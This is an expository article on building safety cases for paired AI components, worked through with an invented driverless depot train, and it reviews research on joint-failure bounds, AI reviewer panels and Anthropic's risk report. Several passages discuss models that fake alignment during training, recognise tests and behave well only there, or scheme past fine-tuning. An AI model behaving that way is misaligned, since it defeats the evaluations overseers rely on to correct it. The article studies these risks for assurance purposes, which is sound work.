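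The proof covers the case where obstacle detection fails and lane detection works, and in that case the guard is as good as the original one. If both fail, the lane fault may mislead the guard into ignoring an obstacle that it has detected correctly. Suppose the system fails 20% of the time from a lane fault alone and 90% of the time from an obstacle fault that the guard does not correct, and a lane fault misleads the guard 90% of the time. When both functions are faulty, the paper's formulas give a failure probability of 20% with the original guard, 85% with Synergistic Simplex and 92% with no guard. Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal, which is true only if lane faults rarely mislead the guard.

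Both faults could easily occur together in their test system, because a single neural network detects lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. Bansal and colleagues reply that a car needs correct lane detection to drive safely anyway, just as it needs working brakes. That is a fair answer when the car drifts out of its lane, but it is less convincing when there is an obstacle that the original guard would have braked for.

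Under this definition, the guard may not use any function on which obstacle detection depends, since one fault could then cause errors in both. But lane detection may depend on that same function and still count as independent, so the fault can reach the guard through lane detection. A safety case that adopts this definition should also require that lane detection and obstacle detection have no common source, or show that faults in that source are rare enough.

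### Bounding joint failure from measurements

Some bounds hold whatever the dependence between components. For two detectors with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the Fréchet bounds are

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

The joint miss rate reaches the upper bound when one detector misses only obstacles that the other also misses. If A and B each miss 1 in 1,000, the upper bound is also 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times the joint limit. The operator then gets no credit for having a second detector. The corresponding bound for components that must all work is often just as unhelpful. If four agents each succeed on 75% of tasks, the guaranteed minimum rate at which all four succeed is zero.

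Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow such bounds with measurements of how components behave together. They demonstrated the method on four agents that ran the same model on 717 tasks, and asked how often all four would succeed:

1. Record which agents succeed on each task.
2. Calculate how often each agent succeeds and how often each pair succeeds together, which gives 10 rates. Adding the groups of three gives 14.
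3. Put a confidence interval around each rate, wide enough for all the intervals to be right together with 95% confidence.
4. Consider every possible set of probabilities for the 16 combinations of success and failure that fits those intervals, and find the lowest probability that all four agents succeed.

The certified minimum probability that all four agents succeed was 0.25 with single agents and pairs, and rose to 0.41 with groups of three. Positive dependence makes this joint success more likely. The depot operator is instead concerned that the backups will all fail, and the same calculation can give an upper limit on the probability of that.

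The agents all succeeded on 53% of the tasks. An ordinary lower confidence limit on that count would be about 0.50, which is better than 0.41 and much easier to calculate. Bhardwaj and colleagues provide for a direct count when someone has run the whole system. Their method is useful when nobody has, for example if an operator owns three detectors but has tested them only in pairs. Suppose the three pairs jointly miss 8, 5 and 3 obstacles in 100,000, ignoring measurement uncertainty. The three detectors cannot all miss the same obstacle more often than any one pair does, so their joint miss rate is at most 3 in 100,000. With only two detectors, the operator would have to measure the joint miss rate directly, so the method would save no testing.

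Filling gaps in the data by fitting a standard model of dependence can give wrong estimates. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example with three components that each succeed 60% of the time, where both components in any pair succeed 46.5% of the time. A common statistical model, the Gaussian one-factor model, implies that all three succeed together 39.2% of the time. Another distribution has exactly the same rates for single components and pairs but a rate of only 33.0% for all three, so data on single components and pairs are not enough to determine which is correct.

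If the true figure is 33.0%, more data makes the fitted model's estimate more precise but leaves it centred on 39.2%. In simulations, a lower limit that should have been valid 95% of the time was valid in 36% of runs with 250 tasks and 1% of runs with 2,000. When the Gaussian model was correct, the limit was valid about 95% of the time at every sample size. The interval-based method gave a valid limit in all 1,600 runs.

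This method still assumes that tasks are independent and drawn from the same distribution as future ones. Allowing for some dependence between tasks, by reducing their effective number from 717 to 478, lowered the certified minimum only from 0.41 to 0.38. The same-distribution assumption is more restrictive, because the operator has to start again whenever a supplier retrains detector B.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also provide a test for people who check results as they arrive instead of fixing the length of a trial in advance. It works like a bet that the system is better than some required level. The stake starts at 1, grows with each success and shrinks with each failure, and the system earns a certificate when the stake reaches 20. A system that is no better than the required level has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the operator can stop at any time.

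The test would not shorten the depot's trial, which would still need about 300,000 obstacles without a joint miss. It also does not detect when the system gets worse, so the operator would need a separate way to do that. In one check, a certified system failed 340 times in a row and kept its certificate. This is mathematically correct because the 5% refers to the chance of ever reaching 20.

### Tracing and removing shared causes

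Engineers can also look for the causes of joint failure directly. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) does this for panels of AI reviewers that vote on risky changes to computer systems. In one example, an agent proposes to delete a copy of a database. A monitoring service wrongly reports that nobody is using the copy, while network records and the database's own status show active users. Three different models that all read the faulty report will probably approve the deletion.

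He and Yu count the smallest number of faults that could reach enough reviewers to carry a vote. Suppose a change needs three approvals from five reviewers, and three of them read the same out-of-date report. The count is 1, because one fault can reach a deciding group. Their argument that a panel can withstand fewer than k faults has four premises:

1. Approving an unsafe change is always a mistake, and every such mistake comes from a fault on the list, which includes each reviewer's own errors.
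2. The records show every reviewer that each fault could reach.
3. Where a connection is uncertain, the panel's designers treat it as shared.
4. No set of fewer than k faults reaches enough reviewers to approve a change.

Adding reviewers does not help if the number of required approvals stays the same, because the three who share a report can still approve the change. Discovering another shared source can lower the number of independent reviewers but never raise it. For example, two reviewers who query different services appear independent until someone discovers that both services read the same database.

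He and Yu simulated panels in which any two of three reviewers could approve a change and one source of evidence was faulty. When all three read that source, they approved 97.3% of unsafe changes if they were copies of one model and 96.8% if they were different models. When they read separate sources, they approved 6.7%. They also disagreed in about 91% of these cases, compared with 26% when they shared the source, and disagreement would alert a person to the problem. However, He and Yu chose the probability that a fault would mislead each simulated reviewer, so the results confirm their arithmetic but do not show how real models behave. They have written 120 test tasks for real models but report no results from them.

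The weakest premise is that the list of faults is complete. The simulation left out faults shared by all copies of a model. Including them would reduce the count for a single-model panel with separate evidence from 2 to 1, and experiments show that copies of a model often fail together. The count also doesn't measure how likely faults are, so a panel that can withstand any one fault may still be unsafe if two often occur at once.

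He and Yu acknowledge both limits. Treating unknown connections as shared is a sensible precaution, but it works only for connections that someone has thought to ask about. Their other paper, *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, applies a similar rule to the correlation between reviewers' mistakes. The system estimates this correlation from past decisions, but if the reviewers share a model family and there is no better evidence, it assumes a high value, up to 1. In tests on 500 scenarios, a varied panel reduced unsafe approvals from 18.5% with a single reviewer to 0.3%. These results exclude ambiguous scenarios, where reviewers are probably most likely to make the same mistake.

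In the depot, thick fog can affect both detectors, so the count is 1 however different the suppliers are. The operator could remove this cause by fitting a visibility meter that stops the train in fog. In the earlier example, where almost all joint misses happen in fog, this would cut the joint miss rate from 8.1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million if the detectors shared no other cause of failure. That condition is doubtful, so the operator could claim to have removed a large known cause of joint misses, but not to have reached 1 in 100 million.

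### Alignment techniques that may fail together

AI developers face the same question when they combine several alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as intended) in the hope that one will work where another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) argue that combining techniques adds protection only to the extent that the techniques fail in different circumstances. They compare seven techniques against seven failure modes to see how much the weaknesses overlap.

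For example, a developer might train a model on human ratings and also have a second model criticise its answers. Both techniques depend on a person or a model noticing bad answers. A model that only appeared to share its developers' aims could get past both by giving good answers throughout training, so it would be a mistake to count them as independent safeguards.

Comparing techniques by their weaknesses cannot show how often they fail together. Two techniques may both be vulnerable to deception, yet one may detect a deceptive model that the other misses. The comparison is more useful for deciding which technique to add next, since one without the shared weakness is likely to contribute more than one with it.

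### What each argument needs

| Argument | Evidence required | What remains uncertain | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly perfect channel | A test-based failure rate for the complex channel; verification of the simple one, with no failures in testing | The size of the shared doubts, C | Systems that can stop safely and whose hazard a simple device can detect |
| Guard | Proof or strong assurance of the guard, and a source of information that does not depend on the learned component | Whether the system stays within the guard's verified conditions | Machines with clear physical limits, and agents that act through a few well-defined commands |
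| Measured joint bound | Many tasks on which the components ran together, at least in groups | Whether future tasks and model versions will resemble those tested | Groups of agents that fail often enough to count |
| Tracing shared causes | Records of data, tools, models and sources of evidence | Whether the list of causes is complete | Panels of models that read documents or monitoring data |

For the depot, the joint limit is too strict to verify by measurement in a reasonable time, so the operator needs a conventional scanner or guard for at least some obstacles. A scanner suits people, vehicles and large tools, which stand well above the rails, but not flat tarpaulins. The operator would have to rely on the learned detectors for tarpaulins or keep them away from the track.

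Tracing can support an argument for a failure rate, although it does not produce one itself. An assessor has specific reasons to accept a smaller value for C after seeing that the scanner and detector A have separate power supplies, that the train stops in fog, and that someone other than the suppliers has checked the definition of "obstacle".

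## Evidence bundles and what makes an argument reproducible

Whichever argument the depot's operator chooses for the joint limit, it will probably include a measured miss rate for detector A. A regulator or insurer who has to accept that number did not watch the trial, so they need some way to check it. People mean at least three things when they call such a result reproducible:

- Someone who runs the same scripts on the same data gets the same number.
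- Someone who runs a fresh trial, with new obstacles, gets a compatible number.
- A second assessor who reads the same safety case reaches the same verdict.

A result can meet one of these requirements and fail another. If the operator's script counts late reports as detections, everyone who reruns it will get the same wrong miss rate, and only a new trial with different scoring would expose the mistake. Two assessors may also agree on every number but disagree about whether the trial resembled the depot.

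### What an evidence bundle holds

An evidence bundle consists of the test results for a claim and everything another team needs to regenerate and check them. Each item in the table supports a different part of the argument about detector A.

| Item | Example for detector A | Claim that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and tool versions | The model file, the camera software and the type of graphics chip | "These results describe the detector now on the train" |
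| Prompts and settings | How confident A must be before it reports an obstacle | "A ran in the trial as it runs in service" |
| Test inputs and sampling method | Recordings of all 2,995 obstacles, and the rule for choosing them | "The trial estimates the miss rate in this depot" |
| Scoring rule | What counts as an obstacle, and how late a report can be | "A missed no obstacles" |
| Raw outputs | A's answer for every picture, with the time | "The reviewers applied the scoring rule correctly" |
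| Analysis code | The script that turns the count of misses into a limit | "The results support a limit of 1 in 1,000" |
| Analysis plan, dated before the trial | The number of obstacles and of permitted misses | "A detector over the limit had at most a 5% chance of passing" |
| Known failures | Misses outside the trial, and any abandoned trials | "Nothing we know of contradicts the claim" |

A hash, a short code computed from the contents of a file, identifies a model more reliably than a product name does. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash, so comparing hashes shows whether the model on the train is the one used in the trial.

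With the raw outputs, an assessor can repeat the scoring and arithmetic without running the detector. This is useful if the supplier has withdrawn the model, or if rounding on a graphics chip makes the model's outputs vary slightly between runs. But the outputs alone can't prove which model produced them, so someone should rerun at least a sample while the model is still available.

The last two rows protect against selective reporting. Suppose a supplier has a detector right at the limit, runs five separate trials and delivers the results of one that it passed. The detector has a 5% chance of passing each trial, so its chance of passing at least one is

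1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

Every file in the bundle would be genuine, and the scripts would reproduce the reported result exactly. The assessor could discover the problem only from a list of all the trials that the supplier started.

### Published examples

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a trained component. SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that helps drivers on rural roads avoid hitting pedestrians, and its developers released the system and the safety case under an open-source licence. The case follows AMLAS, the set of patterns for models trained for one purpose, which requires 34 items of documentation and evidence. SMIRK's developers label these items with letters and assemble them into a complete case in an appendix, so a critic can identify which item is inadequate.

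SMIRK exists only in a simulator, and its developers state that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. The claims about it concern simulated pedestrians, so a trial on a real road would not test them. Another team could check these claims, but would need the same simulator to generate comparable new scenes.

Dong and colleagues published the code, models, data and results for their reliability calculation, so readers can check whether the doubtful figures behind one upper bound are variances, as labelled, or standard deviations. Without the code, readers could only point out the discrepancy.

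Ron and colleagues, who repeated the launch-program experiment with coding agents, released the programs and their study code. They generated their million tests from a fixed seed, a starting number that makes a random-number generator repeat the same sequence. They also recorded which agent, model and language produced each program and, for every failed test, the input and the part of the output that was wrong. Anyone can so rerun the programs and recount the joint failures.

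All these counts depend on a reference program whose output was treated as correct. Ron and colleagues checked it with 82 small tests and counted a program as failing if any of its 241 output bits differed from the reference. A mistake in the reference program would reappear in every rerun. Repeating the experiment from the beginning would be a better check, but some of the models were preview versions that suppliers may withdraw. Each combination of agent, model and language also produced only one program, so the study does not show how much a second attempt would differ.

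Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often two agents fail together. They registered their hypotheses in advance and named one arrangement of two agents as the main test, treating other arrangements as secondary. Their published scripts regenerate every statistic in the paper, which prevents copying errors. An analysis plan has to name the statistic as well as the number of tests, because someone who chose the statistic after seeing the data could have reported that changing vendors was harmful or slightly helpful.

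Commercial interests can also make an argument harder to reproduce. Bhardwaj's first paper on agent contracts withheld several formulas because of a patent claim, so outsiders could not have recalculated the scores that used them. Bhardwaj later withdrew the claim, and the second paper gives the formulas in full.

The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), the data format for safety cases, can store an argument in a form that software can read, including which claim each piece of evidence supports. A folder of files does not show these links. If the operator records detector A's version in the SACM file, a program can list every claim that depends on the old version after an update, but a person still has to decide whether those claims remain true.

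### When a fresh trial gives a different number

Suppose detector A detects all 2,995 obstacles in its trial, and a second team repeats the trial with 2,995 new ones. If A's true miss rate is 1 in 2,000, which is well within its limit, the second team has a 44% chance of recording at least two misses. The two results can therefore differ even if neither team has made a mistake.

If A's miss rate is the same in both trials, each miss is equally likely to occur in either one. The chance that all of k misses occur in the second trial is then

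(1/2)^k,

which is about 6% for four misses and 3% for five. By the usual 5% standard, five misses would suggest that something had changed, such as the model, the weather or the way reviewers scored the results. The second team could use the first team's bundle to compare these one by one.

Compatible results may still fail to support the claim. If the operator planned from the start to combine the trials, one miss in 5,990 obstacles would support a limit of 0.8 in 1,000. Two misses would support a limit of 1.05 in 1,000, which is just above A's limit, even though a result of two misses is easily compatible with a result of none.

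### After a supplier changes the model

A supplier may update a model without notice, a risk Lee and colleagues also raise. The old evidence bundle may then describe a model the operator can no longer run. If the model is a file on the train, the operator can detect the change by comparing hashes. But the depot's dispatching agent might use a language model on a supplier's servers, where the operator has no file to check.

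The operator could instead send the same set of requests every day and compare the answers. If an update changes the answer to 1 request in 100, a random set of 299 requests has a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. For a change that affects 1 request in 2,000, the same chance of detection requires about 6,000 requests. This method works only if the model normally gives the same answer to the same request, and many language models do not. Unchanged answers also do not show that the model was safe originally.

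A dynamic safety case links its claims to measurements from the running system, so that a change in conditions prompts someone to review the argument. Dong and colleagues, for example, suggest continually updating the main quantities in their reliability calculation. If grey tarpaulins became more common in the depot, the operator could recalculate A's miss rate from the new operational profile without repeating the trial. Staff would have to count obstacles separately to build that profile, because A's own reports omit the tarpaulins it misses.

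The measurements are useful only if someone acts on them in time. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example based on the template for arguing that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. The developer claims that it will detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days: one to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. The total is seven days only if each step begins as soon as the last one ends. The paper also raises the possibility that executives under commercial pressure might not follow the emergency plan, even if it had worked in a drill.

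Lee and colleagues propose three pieces of software to keep safety cases up to date:

- A builder helps developers write the case. It imports risk assessments and test results, and creates a new version of the case after each round of design or testing.
- A validator helps a government body or accredited assessor check that the case is complete and consistent, that the evidence is authentic and that safety controls still work.
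- A registry stores the approved versions, so that oversight bodies can compare systems and trace changes.

After an update to detector B, the builder should mark every claim that depends on the old trial report as unsupported until the operator has new evidence. Attaching the latest test score to the old claim would be worse than doing nothing, because the case would look current although nobody had checked whether the new test resembled conditions at the depot. The registry would help an accident investigator identify which version of the case applied on a particular day. If it holds only approved cases, though, it will not show how many times a supplier failed to get a case approved, so the operator or regulator would need a separate record of rejected cases.

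### Defeaters and the second assessor

Better records can't ensure that two assessors reach the same verdict, because a safety case also requires judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, tries to confine that judgement to a few stated places. Barrett and colleagues describe three stages:

1. The developer builds a positive case, in which each claim follows logically from the claims beneath it and a side claim that justifies the step. Evidence supports the lowest claims.
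2. Critics look for defeaters, and the developer answers each one or changes the system or the argument.
3. The developer records any remaining doubts, and someone decides whether the risk from them is acceptable.

In the first stage, assessors have to consider how much the evidence adds as well as how probable the claim is. If an assessor was 94% sure that detector A met its limit before the trial and is 95% sure afterwards, the claim is probable but the trial contributed very little. One simple measure of the weight of evidence is

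P(C | E) − P(C),

the probability of claim C given evidence E, minus its probability beforehand. Here it is only 0.01. Barrett and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 sets no minimum value for such measures, so two assessors can both follow the method and still disagree about whether the evidence is enough.

There are three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a report that A missed a tarpaulin last week. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a finding that reviewers overlooked some of A's misses. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence may not support the claim even if the evidence is accurate, such as the trial having taken place only in dry weather. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim above that one count as unsupported.

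This rule gives critics considerable power. Developers who write a safety case are trying to show that their own product is safe, so they tend to notice evidence in its favour. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend three rounds of criticism: by the team itself, by colleagues who did not write the case, and by outsiders. They compare this to a trial, where the defence and the prosecution each argue one side. They also cite an outside review that found a missile defence system could launch by accident. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to reviewers who were not trying to confirm that the system was safe.

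The third stage is difficult when a doubt concerns something new. A developer may rely on monitoring because nobody can list every future kind of cyberattack. But if the monitoring might miss new attacks, the developer has to estimate the risk from attacks that nobody can describe yet. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead argue that the wider system would recover from an attack.

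### How doubts add up

Barrett and colleagues also tried to quantify confidence in the seven-day claim, which requires seven components to hold. Three are claims about detecting the attack, revising the case and shutting the model down, each with its own evidence. Another three are side claims that this evidence is relevant, and the last is a side claim that the steps follow one another without delay.

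If the assessor's confidence in the components is p₁ to p₇, the "sum of doubts" method gives

P(all seven hold) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)].

With the same confidence p in each component, the right-hand side becomes 7p − 6. For 95% confidence overall,

7p − 6 = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929.

The "product" method multiplies the seven values instead:

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927.

Both methods therefore require about 99.3% confidence in each component. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely hard, especially for predictions such as whether executives will follow an emergency plan. In a second example, they assigned values of 60%, 90% and 80% to the evidence for the three main claims. When they included their values for the side claims, the product was only 20% and the sum of doubts gave zero.

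They state that both methods assume independent components, but only the product does. The chance that at least one component fails cannot exceed the sum of their individual chances of failing, however the failures are related, so the sum of doubts always gives a valid lower limit on confidence. This limit is exact when no two components can fail together, which is a different condition from independence.

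If nothing is known about how the components are related, the overall confidence can be anywhere from 7p − 6 to p. At the upper end, all seven doubts have the same cause, and 95% confidence in each component is enough for 95% overall. Barrett and colleagues recognise that the three steps in their example might depend on the same staff and budget. Such sharing would tend to raise the overall confidence for a given p, because the components would more often hold or fail together. A developer therefore needs 99.3% confidence in each component to guarantee 95% overall, but less could be enough if the doubts overlap.

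The more parts an argument has, the less doubt each part can have. If the doubts are summed, an argument with 100 components needs 99.95% confidence in each to keep the total doubt to 5%. In a seven-part argument about detector A, a trial at the usual 5% risk would already account for all of that doubt. Reducing the trial's risk to 0.7% would take about 4,940 obstacles without a failure instead of 2,995. This comparison also treats the trial's confidence level as a degree of belief in the claim, which a prior would have to justify.

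Both methods can make a careful argument look worse than a careless one. If an author replaces one vague claim with five explicit ones, each new claim adds a doubt to the calculation, even if the vague claim covered all five. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust the numbers for this, but assessors may disagree about the adjustment too. They recommend using the results mainly to compare versions of an argument. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases. Only one had a positive view of numerical confidence, and 13 had a negative one.

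### A panel made from one model

The calculation needs a probability for each component, and experts' estimates often differ widely. A Delphi study is one established way to combine them. Experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave the instances roles such as economist or policy analyst and ran up to five rounds, stopping early if the estimates were close enough.

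Barrett and colleagues first tested the panel on 100 forecasting questions published after the model's training data ended. Its probabilities were better calibrated than those of human forecasters on Metaculus, meaning they matched more closely how often the events happened. The panel then estimated how likely eight defeaters from the cyber template were to be justified. For example, it estimated a 69% probability for the doubt that serious attacks may stay undisclosed, and 19% for the doubt that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning. Across ten runs, the standard deviation for each defeater was between 4 and 7 percentage points.

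This is good evidence that the panel is repeatable, but repeatability is a weak reason to trust it. Every member is the same model, and instances of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' main experiment, the failures of two such instances had a correlation of 0.916. If the 50 panel members' errors were that similar, Kohli's formula for the value of a panel would give

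50 / (1 + 49 × 0.916) ≈ 1.1

independent votes. The two agents passed work between them, while Barrett and colleagues used different roles and a high randomness setting to vary the answers, so the true value could be higher. But even at 0.391, the average correlation among Kohli's nine different models, 50 members would be worth only about 2.5 votes.

The procedure also gives more weight in the final average to members whose estimates change least between rounds, although a member can be consistently wrong. Seven of the eight defeaters received estimates between 62% and 73%, which gives a developer little help in deciding which to investigate first. Well-calibrated estimates can still be this close together, since a forecaster who gave every question the same probability would be perfectly calibrated if that probability matched the overall share of events that happened.

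In the forecasting test, the panel was more often wrong when its members disagreed, although the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. An assessor could therefore treat disagreement as a reason to investigate, without treating agreement as reassurance. Barrett and colleagues suggest adding human experts, who could notice a mistake that every instance makes.

### Separate lines of evidence for one claim

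A second line of evidence for the same claim can also increase confidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood examined such arguments in *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003), using ideas from the study of diverse software. As with two detectors, the benefit depends on whether both lines can be wrong for the same reason.

Barrett and colleagues give a formula for the benefit. If E₁ and E₂ are two items of evidence for claim C, then

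P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

The second item adds most when it would be surprising given the first item alone, but expected if the claim is true.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that detector A meets its limit. A detector passes a trial 80% of the time if it meets the limit and 10% of the time if it doesn't. After one pass, the assessor's confidence rises to 89%. If a second trial has the same pass rates and uses entirely new obstacles, another pass raises it to 98%.

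But suppose both trials use pictures from the same supplier, who has no pictures of grey tarpaulins. A bad detector that passed the first trial would then probably pass the second too. If its chance of passing again is 90%, and a good detector's is 95%, the second pass raises the assessor's confidence only from 88.9% to 89.4%. The second trial adds little because a misleading result in the first makes one in the second more likely. Agreement between the trials is not itself a problem, since two good trials should agree when the claim is true.

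Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains an argument of this kind about misalignment, which means that a model has aims its developers did not intend. The report claims that severe misalignment that is pervasive and unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely. It offers four lines of support:

- experience with earlier models, which suggests that such misalignment is unlikely
- experience with training processes deliberately designed to be adversarial, which suggests that it is somewhat unlikely
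- the particular training processes used for these models, which make it somewhat unlikely
- an assessment of the models' alignment, which makes it unlikely

The combined claim is stronger than any of the four lines alone, which is reasonable if they have different weaknesses. But a model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could mislead the alignment assessment, and an earlier model could have misled its developers in the same way. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. An assessor would have to decide how many of the four lines would still hold if they do.

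### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

A developer may have good reasons to keep some of its evidence confidential. Details of a monitoring system could help someone evade it, and a supplier of depot detectors may not want competitors to see its training images. The public then has to rely on an assessor who has seen more of the evidence.

In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment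 with confidence. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The two assessments agree on the conclusion but differ in their reasons, which matters when the models change. If a new model is much more capable, Jurkovic and colleagues' main reason for low risk no longer applies, but an argument from safeguards might still seem sound. A reader of the public report could not have discovered the difference over monitoring, because the report lacked the examples that revealed it. Reproducing a verdict should therefore include checking which claims each assessor relied on.

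The terms of a review affect how much weight outsiders can give it. Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Without such a statement, readers might not be able to tell whether the company had censored the review.

In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July was low. But METR and Anthropic disagreed about the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

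The public and private versions of Anthropic's report also expressed different levels of certainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true factor could plausibly be higher, although the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. "Less than 2" accurately describes 1.97, but a reader who saw only those words might imagine a much wider margin.

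METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the company's index of benchmarks were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices in the analysis. Outsiders could not fully repeat the assessment to see which choices mattered, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

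METR's newer terms deal with part of this problem. For the November review, it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. METR (2026) also revised an earlier review of Anthropic's February report and published both versions with an account of the differences, so readers could see how its opinion had changed.

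An evidence bundle can treat confidential items in a similar way. For each item, the public version could give a hash, the claim it supports, who has examined it and whether their verdict depends on it. A later assessor could use the hash to confirm that the company had not replaced the file. For example, if the supplier of detector A showed its training pictures only to the operator's assessor, the assessor could still state publicly that the pictures included no tarpaulins.

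## A complete template worked through

A safety case for a pair of AI components has to cover how often each one fails, how often both fail together, whether the tests resemble real use, and when the results stop applying. The template below has a goal for each of these. The template and all the figures for the depot train are invented for illustration, and no railway uses the template.

### The template

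Curly brackets mark the blanks. SCSC calls a defeater a "challenge" and draws it as a goal or item of evidence with a dashed arrow to the element it attacks.

- Top goal: In use, {channel 1} and {channel 2} both miss no more than {joint limit} of {demands} in {operating conditions}.
  - Context: {site, system and speed}; {what counts as a demand and as a miss}
  - Assumption: Either channel alone can bring {system} to {safe state} in time.
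  - Evidence: {record of joint misses in supervised running}
  - Defeater: {a kind of demand that the definition leaves out}
  - Strategy: Argument from test results, their match with use, and a rule for withdrawing the case
    - Channel goal (one for each channel): In tests, {channel} misses no more than {channel limit} of {demands}.
      - Context: {version, settings and scoring rule}
      - Assumption: {what the trial takes for granted about scoring and sampling}
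      - Evidence: {trial report, with a miss rate for each condition}
      - Defeater: {a reason the trial may understate misses}
    - Joint goal: In tests, {channel 1} and {channel 2} both miss no more than {joint limit} of {demands}.
      - Context: {the conditions that divide up the demands, and how common each is}
      - Assumption: {how the channels' misses are related within each condition}
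      - Evidence: {count or calculation of joint misses}
      - Defeater: {a shared cause that the conditions do not capture}
      - Stopping goal (optional): {Condition detector} brings {system} to {safe state} for at least {share} of {demands} in {worst condition}.
        - Context: {definition of the worst condition}
        - Assumption: {how the cases it misses compare with those it catches}
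        - Evidence: {trial of the condition detector}
        - Defeater: {a way the worst condition could go unnoticed}
    - Match goal: The demands and conditions in the tests match those in {place of use}.
      - Context: {description of the operating conditions}
      - Assumption: {what will stay the same}
      - Evidence: {log of demands and conditions in use}
      - Defeater: {a difference that the log would not show}
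    - Withdrawal goal: {Operator} takes {system} out of service within {time} of {trigger}.
      - Context: {list of triggers}
      - Assumption: {each trigger is noticeable}
      - Evidence: {drill or service record}
      - Defeater: {a change that sets off no trigger}

The channel and joint goals concern test results, and the match goal connects those results to the place of use. Neogi recommends a similar division for any learned component, in which engineers check the component, the assumptions about its setting, and whether the two together have the intended effect. Assumptions about the physical environment need checking during operation as well as at design time, so the argument should include the rule for withdrawal.

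SCSC does not allow undeveloped goals in a published template, and every branch in this template ends in evidence. But an author can evade that rule by writing an unsupported claim as an assumption.

### The depot's first version

The operator fills in the template and leaves out the optional stopping goal.

| Goal | Context | Assumption | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top: In use, detectors A and B both miss no more than 1 in 100,000 obstacles, in all weather | This depot; a miss is no report before the braking point | Either detector alone can stop the train in time | Supervised running: 20,000 obstacles, no joint misses | "Obstacle" may leave out flat objects |
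| Channel: In tests, A misses no more than 1 in 1,000 obstacles | The model file and camera now on the train | Reviewers noticed every miss | Trial report: A missed 9.01% in thick fog and 0.01% otherwise | Reviewers may have seen A's answers first |
| Channel: In tests, B misses no more than 1 in 1,000 obstacles | The model file and lidar now on the train | Reviewers noticed every miss | Trial report: the same two rates as A | The trial had few glossy black objects |
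| Joint: In tests, A and B both miss no more than 1 in 100,000 obstacles | Thick fog (1% of obstacles) and ordinary conditions (99%) | In each condition, a miss by A makes a miss by B no more likely | Calculation from both trial reports | Neither detector may have learned to recognise tarpaulins |
| Match: The trial obstacles and weather match the depot's | A description of the depot's weather, light and track | Next year will resemble last year | A year's log, kept by staff | Staff may not log objects that cause no trouble |
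| Withdrawal: The operator ends driverless running before the train next moves after a trigger | New model file, moved sensor, new type of obstacle, joint miss | Any new model has a new hash | A drill with an altered model file | A gradual change in the weather is not a trigger |

Existing railway work could help with some of these entries. The operator could write the match goal's context using DIN DKE SPEC 99004, a 2025 German specification for describing rail operating conditions, which *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) cites. The safe.trAIn project, which aims to build a safety case for a driverless regional train, could supply defeaters for the channel goals. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) uses that train to work through three concerns: wrong data labels, problems with synthetic data and lack of robustness. For each, it derives verifiable requirements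 and then collects evidence that the train meets them.

The first version fails at the joint goal. Both detectors meet their own limits, but the calculation gives 8.1 joint misses in 100,000 obstacles, nearly all of them in fog. In GSN, a reviewer would put a cross through the joint goal, and the top goal would lose its support.

The supervised running did not reveal this. It recorded no joint misses in 20,000 obstacles, which supports only an upper limit of about 15 joint misses in 100,000. A pair that jointly misses 8.1 in 100,000 would also record none in 20,000 about one time in five.

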